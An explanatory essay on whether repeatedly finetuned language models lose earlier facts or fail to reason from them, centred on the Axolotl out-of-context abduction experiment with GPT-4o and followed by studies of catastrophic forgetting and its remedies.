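# Catastrophic forgetting versus out-of-context reasoning in repeatedly finetuned language models

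## Two ways a model can fail to use what it was taught

A language model can learn facts in training and then, after further training on other material, give answers that show no trace of them. The model may have lost the facts, which is catastrophic forgetting, or it may still have them but fail to draw the right conclusion from them, which is a failure of out-of-context reasoning. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) describes a case that could be either. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on statements about Axolotl, a fictitious chatbot that answers in words beginning with vowels, and then trained it over seven rounds to answer that way itself. The model came to use many more words beginning with vowels. It named itself Axolotl more often at first and less often later, and the paper leaves open whether forgetting was the reason.

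### What finetuning does to a model

A language model takes in a text and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that training has adjusted. Finetuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. For each example, the training program computes the loss, which measures how improbable the model made the desired answer, and shifts the weights a small distance in the direction that lowers it. With weights θ, loss L and step size η, one step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ). A new fact is therefore stored as small changes spread over numbers that also determine everything else the model can do, not as a separate entry like one in a database.

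Iterative finetuning repeats this in several rounds. Each round starts from the weights the last one left, so damage from one round carries into all the later ones unless a later round happens to undo it. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby et al., 2026) describes the process one fact at a time. Training on the i-th fact produces an update Δᵢ, which turns the weights θᵢ₋₁ into θᵢ. The model saved at the end of a round is called a checkpoint.

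When a model is asked a question, it receives only the prompt, which includes the question and any accompanying instructions or earlier conversation. It can't look at its training text. For example, O'Neill and colleagues train a model on invented facts, one of which is that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They then ask it how to make solid Zorvathine liquid. The question doesn't state the fact, so anything training contributes to the answer must come through the weights.

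### Erased or out of reach

Catastrophic forgetting is a large drop in performance on earlier training content caused by later training. McCloskey and Cohen described it in 1989 in a small network that had learned the seventeen single-digit sums containing a one. When they then trained it on the sums containing a two, its accuracy on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five trials and to zero by the fifteenth (French, 1999, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*).

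People forget more gradually than this, as did the volunteers who learned two lists of word pairs in the human experiments that McCloskey and Cohen had in mind. French attributes the difference to the network's single set of shared weights, which also lets it generalise. If each possible setting of the weights is a point in a space, learning the first set of patterns moves the network to a point that works for them, and learning the second set moves it to another. Forgetting is catastrophic when the new point is useless for the old patterns, which can happen even after a short move.

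The definition is based only on performance, so it doesn't distinguish between two possible causes of a drop: erasure, where the weights no longer hold the earlier content, and loss of access, where they still hold it but ordinary questions no longer bring it out. This distinction is nearly as old as the problem. French reviews work in which Hetherington and Seidenberg measured how long a network took to relearn what it had apparently lost. It often relearned very quickly, which suggests that much of the old learning had survived. French adds that later work found deeper forgetting.

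In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) call loss of access in language models "spurious" forgetting. The model keeps the knowledge, but its performance falls because it has lost its alignment with the old task, meaning roughly its readiness to apply what it knows in the form the task requires. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) conclude in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* that accuracy measured at one point in training cannot show whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden.

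Loss of access is easier to establish than erasure. If a change that supplies no information about the old fact brings it back, the weights must have held it, so one such recovery is enough. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence of erasure, because a different method might have succeeded. Claims of erasure therefore tend to rest on repeated failures and deserve more caution.

### Reasoning from premises that are not in the prompt

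A model may fail to use a fact it has stored and can recall if the right answer requires a further inference. The researcher Owain Evans gave an example in a 2023 talk, *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*. Suppose a prompt contains the premises "A implies B" and "A", then asks whether B is true, and the model may write out its steps before it answers. This is in-context reasoning, and current models handle simple cases easily. Now suppose the two premises appeared in separate training documents, the prompt contains only the question, and the model must answer at once. It has to recall the premises from its weights and combine them without writing anything down. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues, uses a similarly simple test, in which a model that has seen a < b and b < c only in training has to judge whether a < c.

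Out-of-context reasoning is drawing a conclusion, without written reasoning steps, from facts that were learned in training and do not appear in the prompt. Evans (2026) uses a broader definition in the primer *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*. He requires only that the reasoning be absent from the prompt and the output, so he also counts arithmetic done without intermediate steps on numbers given in the prompt. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, define it as the ability to deduce implications by associating concepts, and they argue that the same mechanism produces both sound generalisations from new facts and false ones. For repeatedly finetuned models, the first, narrower definition is the useful one, because later training can remove only premises that were stored in the weights.

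It also matters when the model combines the premises. Evans said in his talk that the model might retrieve them one after another while it computes its answer, or it might have already combined them during training, so that it only has to retrieve the stored conclusion. In the second case, it seems possible for later finetuning to damage the conclusion but not the premises. The model would then appear unable to reason because it had forgotten the conclusion.

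Out-of-context reasoning comes in three forms.

In deduction, the model goes from a name to the behaviour that the training text attached to it. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) finetuned models on descriptions of made-up chatbots, one of which, Pangolin, answers in German. They prompted the model to respond as Pangolin to an ordinary English question. A model that replies in German has turned a statement about Pangolin into behaviour. In a harder version, the prompt mentions only a company, Latent AI. Another training document states that Latent AI makes Pangolin, so the model has to combine two facts. In both versions, the prompt contains a name from the training text, which the model can use to retrieve the rest.

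In induction, a model infers a rule or hidden fact from many examples that share it. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, finetuned a model only on distances between known cities and an unknown "City 50337", such as its distance of 16,900 km from Sydney. They used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that no nearby place would reveal the location. No single document identified the city, but the finetuned model could say that City 50337 is Paris and answer questions about its country and food. The hidden fact can also be about the model's own behaviour. In an example from Evans's primer, a model trained to prefer risky financial choices, on data that never mentions risk, describes itself as "risk-loving". The ability to describe a trained behaviour that no training text described is called behavioural self-awareness.

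Abduction goes from an observation to the hypothesis that best explains it. Imran and colleagues give the example of a wet lawn, which suggests rain, though on a dry day with a sprinkler nearby the sprinkler is the better guess. Unlike a deduction, the conclusion can be wrong when every premise is true. In out-of-context abduction the candidate explanations come from training: the model has learned what several chatbots do, it meets behaviour typical of one of them, and it has to work out which. Imran and colleagues set two conditions for success. For a persona c, a rival c′ and observed behaviour x, they require

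P(c | x) > P(c′ | x) and P(c | x) > P(c).

The first condition is that the model names the right persona more often than the wrong one. The second is that it names the right persona more often than it did before it saw the behaviour. This comparison matters because a model that has just been trained on hundreds of statements about three chatbots may give one of their names regardless of what it has observed.

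The Axolotl case involves both induction and abduction, which rely on different training data. A model trained on many answers full of vowel words could, in principle, work out by induction that it answers in vowel words. But none of those answers contains the name "Axolotl", so to infer it by abduction, the model has to use the earlier descriptions.

### Descriptions and demonstrations

The argument depends on distinguishing two kinds of training text. Descriptions, which researchers also call declarative data, state what a persona does without showing it. For example, the training set of Imran and colleagues includes the description "Axolotl only uses words that begin with vowels in its responses." Demonstrations, or procedural data, show the behaviour without naming or describing it, as in "Every opportunity is available one expects."

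If a single training example had paired the name with a sample of the behaviour, a correct answer would prove little, because the model could be recalling the name from similar text, much as it completes a familiar phrase. Berglund and colleagues draw the same contrast between a model that reproduces a memorised example matching the prompt and one that has to work out how a description applies to a prompt that shares no keywords with it.

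Imran and colleagues therefore checked their 300 descriptive questions and answers by hand to make sure none contained an instance of the behaviour. To produce the demonstrations, they gave a language model an instruction that described the vowel rule but left out the name, then replaced the instruction with a blank before training on the answers. They also trained treatment and control models. Only the treatment models received the descriptions before the later rounds of finetuning, so a difference between the two sets in those rounds should come from the descriptions.

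### From stored fact to spoken answer

After its rounds of vowel training, the model can work out that it is Axolotl and say so when asked its name only if four conditions hold. The weights must still store the fact that Axolotl answers in vowel words, and the question must be able to elicit that fact. The model must infer that the description applies to itself, and it must still be able to output the name.

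A model can fail to use what it was taught either because the information has been erased or because the model has lost access to it. Access depends partly on the question. "What does the Axolotl chatbot do?" contains the chatbot's name, whereas "What is your name?" contains neither the name nor the behaviour. A model can therefore answer the first question correctly and the second incorrectly without having forgotten anything in between.

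The third link can break even when the model recalls the fact. Asked whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen, a model may reply that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C, which is true but doesn't answer the question, so O'Neill and colleagues grade such replies separately. A model may also fail at self-identification, meaning it doesn't recognize that a fact is about itself. Berglund and colleagues illustrate this with an amnesiac Brad Pitt who reads about Brad Pitt in a newspaper and learns the facts without knowing they are about him. A model could likewise know the description of Axolotl and answer in vowel words without ever connecting the two.

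The fourth link fails when training has narrowed the outputs so much that the model can no longer give the answer it would otherwise have reached. In the extreme case, called mode collapse, the model gives only a few kinds of output whatever the question. Imran and colleagues mention this as a risk of the vowel training. The model can still give the name by saying "I am Axolotl" instead of "My name is Axolotl", which breaks the rule, but explaining the rule using only words that begin with vowels is much harder.

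For answers reached by this route, the chance of a correct name is a product of four probabilities, each conditional on the links before it:

P(correct name) = P(stored) × P(reached) × P(inferred) × P(expressed).

Halving any one factor halves the result, so a falling rate of correct names does not show which factor fell. The links also need not correspond to separate events inside the model. Imran and colleagues consider the possibility that training places a persona's name and description close together in the model's internal representations, so that the behaviour calls up the name by association. Retrieving the fact and making the inference would then be a single step.

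A model can learn to give vowel-heavy answers without any of the four links, because demonstrations train that habit directly. The control models also learned it, though more slowly, without having seen a description of Axolotl. A model can therefore behave more and more like Axolotl while any link between the description and the name weakens.

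## The Axolotl experiment

Imran posted the first results in *Cross-context abduction*, published in November 2024 on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers often share early work. He called them first positive results and warned that he had not yet tested extensively whether they would replicate. The paper with Lamb and Atkinson followed in August 2025. Its main figures match the post's, down to the round at which each curve turns, so the paper seems to be a more formal analysis of the same training runs.

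### Three chatbots and 900 descriptions

Besides Axolotl, Imran used two chatbots from Berglund and colleagues: Pangolin, which answers in German, and Albatross, which answers only "yes" or "no" and is always wrong. He invented Axolotl because its behaviour comes in degrees. Almost any English answer contains some words that begin with vowels, so a researcher can rank answers by their share of such words and train a model on increasing shares.

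For each chatbot, Imran wrote five question-and-answer pairs by hand, and GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, expanded them to 300. Some pairs go from the name to the behaviour ("Tell me something about the Albatross chatbot?"). Others go from the behaviour to the name, such as a question about whom to ask for responses full of words that begin with vowels, with the answer Axolotl. Abduction requires the second direction because it has to end in a name.

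The treatment models, one GPT-4o and one GPT-4o mini, trained on all 900 pairs for one epoch (one pass through the data) with a batch size of 1 (a weight update after every example). The descriptions therefore account for 900 updates. Each model saw each pair once, though the 300 pairs about a given chatbot largely paraphrase one another.

To find out what the models call themselves, Imran had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100 questions such as "State your name and describe your behavioral tendencies." Every question asks for both a name and a behaviour, which the researchers score separately.

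### Experiment 1: examples in the prompt

In the first experiment, the model reads k examples of one chatbot's behaviour before it answers a question about its name. To get the examples, Imran and colleagues instructed a model to follow the behaviour while answering questions from BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions. They kept only Pangolin answers that were entirely in German, Albatross answers that were wrong, and Axolotl answers in which at least 90% of the words began with a vowel. They then presented k of the longest answers as an earlier conversation, as if the model had given them itself, and did this 100 times for each value of k.

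With no examples, the treatment GPT-4o called itself Pangolin 49% of the time, although no description had said it was Pangolin. After one or more German answers, it did so at least 84% of the time, while Axolotl, the next most frequent name, stayed below 1%. This meets both of the paper's conditions for abduction, since GPT-4o named the right persona more often than the others and more often than it had without examples. Each figure comes from 100 answers, so sampling chance is very unlikely to explain the increase.

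By contrast, GPT-4o named Axolotl less often when given example answers made up almost entirely of words beginning with vowels than when given no examples. It also failed to identify Albatross, and GPT-4o mini did not meet the conditions for any of the three names. The control models, which had not been exposed to the names, did not identify with any of them.

Forgetting cannot explain why GPT-4o gave the name Axolotl less often after the vowel-heavy examples, though the paper does not draw this conclusion. The examples were in the prompt, and a prompt does not change a model's weights, so whatever GPT-4o had stored about Axolotl was still there.

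Narrower outputs do not explain it either. *Cross-context abduction* reports that the answers to the name questions contained no more vowel-beginning words after the Axolotl examples than before, so the vowel rule did not prevent the model from giving the name. The remaining explanations are failures at the two middle steps between the stored fact and the answer. Either the examples did not lead the model to the description, or the model did not infer that the description applied to itself.

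GPT-4o could thus fail to recognise itself as Axolotl before any vowel training. When a similar failure appears after several rounds, the cause could be forgetting or a weakness the model had from the start.

This argument rules out forgetting as the cause of the drop, but it doesn't establish that GPT-4o had learned the description of Axolotl well, and a check in the 2024 post gives some reason to doubt that it had. Imran told each treatment model that it was one of the chatbots, with an instruction like "You are Axolotl, responding to a user", and looked for the matching behaviour. GPT-4o mini showed Pangolin's behaviour. GPT-4o showed Albatross's, giving many more false answers than the control model (the post attributes this result to Axolotl, evidently by mistake). Neither model used significantly more words beginning with a vowel when told that it was Axolotl. The models may have stored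 the description poorly, or they may have stored it as a fact without being able to act on it.

The size of the drop is also uncertain because the baseline was an empty prompt. Any series of assistant-like answers might make the model more likely to introduce itself as an ordinary assistant, so a conversation of k normal answers would have been a fairer baseline.

Imran and colleagues first consider whether the length of the names explains why German worked and vowels did not. "Pangolin" takes two tokens after a space and "Axolotl" takes three, which might make Axolotl harder to produce. However, they point out that GPT-4o also described Pangolin's behaviour correctly more often than it described the others', and name length does not affect that.

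A better explanation may be how much each example reveals. According to the paper's appendix, a switch into German is surprising within the first few words, whereas an answer using only words that begin with vowels becomes surprising gradually. An English sentence that opens with two or three such words is not unusual, so the evidence for Axolotl is spread thinly over the whole text.

### Experiment 2: seven rounds of vowel training

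The second experiment puts the examples in the training data instead of the prompt. The researchers asked models that had never seen the descriptions 1,000 BoolQ questions, with the instruction "Please answer the question only using words that begin with a vowel." The models followed it to very different degrees, and the researchers sorted the answers into seven bins by their share of words beginning with a vowel, from 30–40% to 90–100%. They took the 50 longest answers from each bin, to avoid teaching the models to be extremely brief, and trained the treatment and control models on one bin per round, from the lowest share to the highest.

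Imran writes in the post that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own good answers, was not available to him for GPT-4o. He didn't use expert iteration, which trains a model on the best of its own answers, because it would have spoiled the test. A treatment model might begin an answer with "Axolotl responds with vowels" and then follow that statement. If such answers scored well and went into the next round, the training data would pair the name with the behaviour, and the model would no longer have to infer anything.

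Each vowel round consists of 50 updates, so the seven rounds total 350, compared with 900 on the descriptions. If the vowel rounds made the model forget the descriptions, they did so with less than half as many updates. The comparison is rough because the examples differ in length and the updates differ in size.

The researchers also put the descriptions before the demonstrations, since earlier work suggested that models generalise better when they learn a fact before its implications. But this order exposes the descriptions to forgetting, because the model learns them first.

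After each round, the researchers asked each checkpoint the first 100 BoolQ questions and measured the average share of vowel-beginning words, s. The hypothesis was that after i rounds

E[s(treatmentᵢ)] > E[s(controlᵢ)],

which means that the models with the descriptions should behave more like Axolotl than the models without them. For GPT-4o this held from round 4 onwards. The treatment model reached an average of 0.50 after four rounds, or 200 updates, while the control model needed all seven rounds, or 350 updates, to get there. Both lagged well behind their training data: the treatment model had just trained on answers with 60–70% vowel-beginning words, and the control model on answers with 90–100%. GPT-4o mini showed no significant difference between treatment and control.

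Extra finetuning alone could explain why the treatment GPT-4o outperformed the control. The control model skipped the first stage of finetuning, so it missed 900 updates as well as the information about Axolotl. A control model trained on 900 descriptions of other chatbots would have separated the effect of that information from the effect of the extra finetuning.

Answer length is another possible cause of the gap. The descriptions were all about equally long, and training on them made the treatment models favour short answers. Imran writes in the post that the share of words beginning with a vowel is sensitive to length, though he thought the later rounds had corrected the bias. The 2025 paper describes the effect on the results as unclear. Length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a bias left over from the descriptions should have been strongest at the start, whereas the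 gap became significant only in round 4.

### The name rises, then falls

The treatment GPT-4o behaved steadily more like Axolotl, but its use of the name Axolotl did not rise steadily. The researchers asked it the 100 name-and-behaviour questions after each round, without any examples in the prompt. It called itself Axolotl increasingly often until round 2, then less often, apart from a spike at round 5. Similarly, it became more and then less likely to say that it replied in words beginning with vowels, even as it used more of them.

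Let Pᵢ(c) be the share of answers in which the treatment model names chatbot c after round i, with P₀ as the share before any vowel training. The paper's two conditions for abduction, that the model names Axolotl more than its rivals and more than before, then become

Pᵢ(Axolotl) > Pᵢ(c′), where c′ is Pangolin or Albatross,

and

Pᵢ(Axolotl) > P₀(Axolotl).

The treatment GPT-4o met them in the following rounds:

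| Round | Vowel-beginning words in the training answers | Updates on demonstrations so far | More than rivals | More than before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30–40% | 50 | no | yes |
| 2 | 40–50% | 100 | no | yes |
| 3 | 50–60% | 150 | yes | yes |
| 4 | 60–70% | 200 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 70–80% | 250 | yes | yes |
| 6 | 80–90% | 300 | yes | no |
| 7 | 90–100% | 350 | yes | no |

Only rounds 3 to 5 satisfy both conditions, and for less encouraging reasons than the table suggests. Axolotl's rate peaked in round 2, when it was not yet ahead of its rivals. It moved ahead in round 3 because Pangolin's rate fell faster than its own. By round 4 the model had stopped calling itself Pangolin, so very few mentions of Axolotl were enough to beat that rival. Each round supplied stronger evidence than the last, so a model that was becoming surer of its identity should have named Axolotl more often each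 time.

The early rise is also hard to attribute to the vowels. Imran started the bins at 30% because about 30–40% of the words in the language model answers he had seen usually began with vowels, so the first 50 training answers were ordinary by that measure. Yet after training on them, GPT-4o called itself both Axolotl and Pangolin more often, though none of the answers was meant to show Pangolin's behaviour. Something else about the round may have raised both rates. The second round is better evidence, because Axolotl's rate kept rising while Pangolin's dropped sharply.

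### Pangolin as a comparison

Kajus, a commenter on the post, was surprised that a model could go through both kinds of finetuning and come to answer with vowel-beginning words without starting to identify as Axolotl. Imran, in *All of Sohaib Imran's Comments + Replies*, conceded that the results were "quite mixed". The sharpest increase in vowel-beginning words came after round 3, when the model was naming Axolotl less, and he wrote that this "throws a wrench" in the hypothesis. He suspected that forgetting or mode collapse was part of the cause.

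Kajus then proposed using Pangolin as a control, and thought that Pangolin's rate fell more slowly than Axolotl's. Imran replied that Pangolin's rate fell faster, apart from the spike after round 1, and reached zero by round 4.

With the direction corrected, the comparison supports Imran's case. Both chatbots had 300 descriptions in the same stage of training. If the vowel rounds had only made the model forget what it learned in that stage, the two names should have faded at a similar pace. Axolotl's name lasted longer, which suggests that training on its behaviour helped preserve it.

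But Pangolin is not a neutral comparison. Another commenter, Daniel Tan, asked whether evidence for one persona makes the model less inclined towards the others, and Imran pointed to the decline of Pangolin. Tan replied that Pangolin is incompatible with what the model observes, so the model can rule it out by deduction alone. He suggested a harder case, in which persona A produces random numbers from 1 to 6 and persona B produces random numbers from 1 to 4. A long run of numbers no higher than 4 should favour B without ever excluding A. If each persona's numbers are equally likely, each number in the run multiplies the odds of B over A by (1/4)/(1/6) = 1.5, so ten of them multiply the odds by about 58.

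No rival in the Axolotl experiment is like persona A. An English answer is evidence against Pangolin, and an answer of several words is evidence against Albatross. Pangolin's decline may therefore reflect both forgetting and a reasonable inference from that evidence, and the gap between the two names can't measure either effect separately.

Kajus's second objection was that the hypothesis is that a model uses knowledge from earlier training to reduce its loss in later training, and the treatment GPT-4o's faster progress is enough to support that. Imran replied that he had asked about names to find out whether the model progressed faster because it reasoned that it was Axolotl, and that he could not say so conclusively without more experiments. The falling rate of "Axolotl" hardly matters for Kajus's version of the hypothesis, but it is the main evidence for judging Imran's, and after round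 2 most of that evidence counts against his version.

### Inference or association

Imran and colleagues propose two mechanisms that could lead a model from vowel-heavy answers to the name "Axolotl".

In latent multi-hop reasoning, the model takes two steps without writing them down. It first infers a description ("answers in words that begin with vowels") from the examples, and then recalls which chatbot has that description. Finetuning on only three chatbots helps with the first step, because it makes their descriptions more prominent than the many others that might fit the examples.

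The alternative, which they call associative parameter space activation, needs no inference. Finetuning gives the name c and its descriptions d similar representations inside the model, so that

‖φ(c) − φ(d)‖ < ε,

where φ turns a piece of text into a point in the model's internal space and ε is a small distance. Examples of the behaviour activate the description, and the name lights up along with it because it lies close by. Imran's illustration in the post is Pangolin. The model already represents the word "German" near actual German words, and finetuning pulls "Pangolin" towards "German", so German text in a prompt makes "Pangolin" a likelier thing to write.

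If the model used multi-hop reasoning, it should also be able to work out which chatbot would not have produced certain answers, or whether it shares its name with an amphibian. Association alone would not support either inference. The experiment can't separate the two mechanisms because all 100 questions ask directly for the model's name and behaviour.

Association is a natural explanation for Experiment 1. German words have much in common besides their language, and they appear together in training text. Words that begin with vowels have little else in common, and a model that processes tokens doesn't see letters directly. As the paper notes, however, both association and reasoning depend on links between descriptions and examples that the model formed before any finetuning, so weak links would hamper both. The result therefore doesn't favour association over reasoning.

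The timing of the results counts against an idea Imran raised in the post, that the model might have an "aha" moment in which it works out that it is Axolotl and then answers accordingly. If so, further vowel training should reinforce that realisation, and the model should give the name more often as it uses more vowel-beginning words. The model gave the name Axolotl most often at round 2, before the treatment model had a significant lead in vowel-beginning words. By the time the lead appeared in round 4, it had been giving the name less often for two rounds. The models also did not use more vowel-beginning words when Imran told them that they were Axolotl. If the content of the descriptions helped at all, it seems more likely that it made the vowel rule easier to pick up than that GPT-4o adopted the behaviour because it had recognised itself.

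### How far one set of runs can go

Some of the movement in the curves may be due to chance. For a rate near one half, 100 answers give a standard error of 5 percentage points, so two checkpoints with the same underlying rate can differ by ten points by chance. The spike at round 5 is a single checkpoint, and without it the rate for the name might have fallen to its starting level one round earlier.

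Asking one checkpoint more questions doesn't reveal how much results vary between training runs. A second GPT-4o trained on the same data in a different order might peak at another round or not at all. Imran did not fix the random seeds, because he didn't know at the time that the service allowed it. The results also come from one persona, since only Axolotl's behaviour can be taught by degrees, and from two models by one company. They show that a model's behaviour and the name it claims can move in opposite directions, but not how often this happens or after how much training.

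Imran and colleagues attribute the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to size, and conjecture that out-of-context abduction appears only in sufficiently capable models. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and when they gave the models the chatbot names directly, the larger one showed no clear advantage.

The paper offers catastrophic forgetting as a possible explanation for the decline after round 2 and leaves open whether the decline counts against abduction. The post adds mode collapse as another possibility, since the later rounds train the model on increasingly narrow text. If forgetting is the cause, the later checkpoints should also do worse on questions about Axolotl that don't concern the model itself, such as which chatbot answers in words beginning with vowels. The treatment models had trained on questions like these. The paper reports no test of whether the checkpoints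 could still answer them, so the decline in the name is compatible with anything from complete loss of the descriptions by round 7 to no loss at all.

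## How later finetuning makes a model lose earlier facts

Later training can damage a stored fact because the fact and the new data use the same weights. Whether a particular update does damage depends largely on its direction. Suppose a model has learned dataset A and now has weights θ_A. One step of training on dataset B, with step size η, moves the weights to

θ_B = θ_A − η∇L_B(θ_A),

where L_B is the loss on B. If the step is small, the loss on A changes by roughly its own gradient times the movement:

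L_A(θ_B) − L_A(θ_A) ≈ −η ∇L_A(θ_A) · ∇L_B(θ_A).

The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If it is positive, training on B also improves the model on A, but if it is negative, the gradients oppose each other and the loss on A rises. Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models*, use a negative dot product as their condition for catastrophic forgetting.

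### An example with two weights

In a simple example, a model with weights u and v turns an input (x₁, x₂) into the output ux₁ + vx₂. Its loss is half the squared error, so the gradient for each training example is the error times the input. Fact A is that the input (1, 1) should give 2, and fact B is that (1, 0) should give 0.

At u = 1 and v = 0.8, the output for A is 1.8. The error is −0.2, the loss is 0.02 and the gradient is (−0.2, −0.2). The output for B is 1, which gives an error of 1 and a gradient of (1, 0). The dot product is −0.2, so with a step size of 0.1 the formula predicts that the loss on A will rise by 0.02. The step lowers u to 0.9, and the loss on A actually rises by 0.025, from 0.02 to 0.045. The extra 0.005 comes from the curvature of the loss, which a first-order formula omits.

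The formula fails completely when the model has learned A perfectly. At u = v = 1, the error on A is zero, so its gradient is zero and the formula predicts no forgetting, whatever B contains. But a step on B lowers u to 0.9 and raises the loss on A to 0.005. A's gradient is then nonzero and opposes B's, and each further step on B raises the loss on A further. Once the model has learned B, u is 0, the output for A is 1 instead of 2, and the loss on A is 0.5.

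Finetuning experiments usually start near such a point, because the model has just finished learning A. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, therefore use the next term of the approximation. If training moves the weights by Δ in total, then

forgetting ≈ ½ ‖Δ‖² κ,

where κ is the curvature of the old loss in the direction of the movement. In the example the weights moved a distance of 1 along a direction with curvature 1, which gives the correct 0.5. Real losses are less regular. When Watts and colleagues finetuned language models with 60 million weights on computer code, the estimate usually came out higher than the forgetting they measured, and it was furthest off at high learning rates (large step sizes) and after long pretraining.

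*Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) explained forgetting between successive tasks with the idea that a flat minimum protects old learning. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) found that language models forgot a first task much less when training on that task had ended in a flat minimum.

The direction in which the weights move can matter more than the distance. If B is instead the fact that (1, −1) should give 4, training moves the weights from u = v = 1 to u = 3 and v = −1. That is almost three times as far as with the original B, but u + v is still 2, so the model still gets A exactly right.

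### Two thousand facts and a second dataset

To measure forgetting in full-sized language models, Chen and colleagues trained the open models Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on 2,000 facts until the models answered every one correctly. They used three kinds of facts. The first was random key-value pairs, such as the key e6395973 with the value 8219acf2. The other two were general-knowledge questions from PopQA and TriviaQA that the model could not already answer. The researchers then trained each model on a second dataset and tested it again on the original 2,000 facts.

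Some of the second datasets were also factual: three other collections of facts, and for Llama also fresh examples of the same kind as the first dataset. The rest were chat, programming and mathematics. The percentages of facts that the models still recalled, averaged over the second datasets, were:

| Facts learned first | Llama, after factual data | Llama, after other data | Mistral, after factual data | Mistral, after other data |
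|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random key-value pairs | 13.5 | 38.9 | 15.0 | 16.8 |
| PopQA | 47.0 | 58.4 | 82.9 | 96.8 |
| TriviaQA | 39.8 | 57.9 | 83.2 | 75.3 |

In all three cases, Llama forgot more when the second dataset was factual. It forgot the most after finetuning on LAMA, a collection of simple factual statements, and then recalled 2.1% of the key-value pairs, 7.7% of PopQA and 4.3% of TriviaQA.

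Mistral kept most of its PopQA and TriviaQA facts. Chen and colleagues trained it with one-fifth of the learning rate they used for Llama, and higher learning rates tend to cause more forgetting, so the result may not reflect a difference between the models.

The two-weight model suggests why similar data should interfere more. There the dot product of the gradients equals

(error on A) × (error on B) × (x_A · x_B),

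where x_A and x_B are the inputs. Inputs with nothing in common make the last factor zero, and then neither fact affects the other. Two questions of the form "The value of key … is?" probably produce similar activity inside a language model, so their gradients fall on many of the same weights. But they require different answers, and a change that makes the new answer likelier can easily make the old one less likely. Llama's results for the key-value pairs fit this account: after it had learned a second set of random pairs, it recalled 0.5% of the first.

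Other results fit less well. Finetuning on new PopQA questions left Llama with 49.8% of its original PopQA facts, far more than finetuning on LAMA did. Finetuning on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, left it with only 9.4% of its TriviaQA facts, less than most of the factual datasets did. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their factual and non-factual datasets differ in other ways they did not control for.

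A further round of finetuning does not necessarily add as much forgetting as it would cause alone. Chen and colleagues also ran a three-stage experiment, in which Llama still recalled 37.0% of the key-value pairs after finetuning on two further factual datasets, WebQA and EntityQuestions. In the two-stage experiment, it had recalled less after either dataset alone, with 33.8% after WebQA and 17.4% after EntityQuestions. This is only one sequence, but it suggests that multiplying the loss after one round may not give a reliable estimate of the loss after seven.

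### Replay and mixed data

The oldest remedy is replay, which mixes some of the earlier examples into the later training. In the two-weight model, training on A and B together leads to u = 0 and v = 2, which gets both facts right. Training on B alone loses A, even though the model could have held both facts. It leaves v at 1 because fitting B does not require changing v.

Chen and colleagues replayed 200 of the 2,000 original facts (10%). When the second dataset was not factual, replay raised Llama's recall of the key-value pairs from 40.1% to 83.9%. The replayed pairs can account for at most ten percentage points of that score, so replay also protected pairs it did not repeat. This doesn't show that the pairs lost without replay were still in the weights. When the second dataset was factual, recall with replay reached only 41.6%.

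They then tried mixing in text that contained none of the facts. In the first stage, Llama memorised sequences of random words alongside the key-value pairs. In the second, it trained on general text alongside the new dataset. Both stages used twice as much added text as original data. When the new dataset was factual, mixing raised average recall of the key-value pairs from 13.5% to 53.2%. Across the three datasets also used to test replay, recall averaged 67.4% with mixing and 41.6% with replay. Mixing also raised recall of the PopQA facts to 84.9% and of the TriviaQA facts to 88.9%. When the new dataset was non-factual, however, replay beat every mixture for all three kinds of facts.

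The remedy's effect depends on which kind of text is used in which stage. General text in the first stage alone lowered recall of the key-value pairs to 8.4%, and random words in the second stage alone lowered it to 2.1%. The remedy therefore can't work merely by giving the model more text.

Chen and colleagues propose that the random words lead the model to store facts in earlier and more varied layers, while the general text makes the second-stage gradient less directly opposed to the first. Their evidence for the change in storage is modest. When they checked the model's likely next tokens at each layer, the correct token first appeared only one or two layers earlier on average, and the spread across layers clearly increased only for the key-value pairs.

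A developer who no longer has the earlier data can sometimes have the model generate a substitute. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) prompted Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chat model with about a billion weights, with only the marker that opens a document, and it generated text resembling its pretraining data. They then finetuned the model to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, while penalising any change in its predictions on that text. The penalty almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. This method protects what the model tends to write unprompted, which may not include earlier finetuning data such as a few hundred descriptions of an invented chatbot.

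### What governs the amount forgotten

The formulas above suggest measuring how far the weights have moved, but Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found a better predictor in how much the model's answers have changed. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence on prompts from the new task:

KL = average over x of Σ_y π₀(y | x) log [π₀(y | x) / π(y | x)].

Here π₀(y | x) is the probability that the model gave answer y to prompt x before finetuning, and π(y | x) is the probability afterwards. The divergence is zero if these probabilities have not changed, and large if answers that were likely before have become very unlikely.

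The first test used a small image network that had learned to classify clothes and to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even label counted as correct for any even digit, so the network could succeed in many ways. After further training on the digits alone, the divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothes, whereas three measures of weight change explained between 34% and 58%. In language models with three billion weights, the divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

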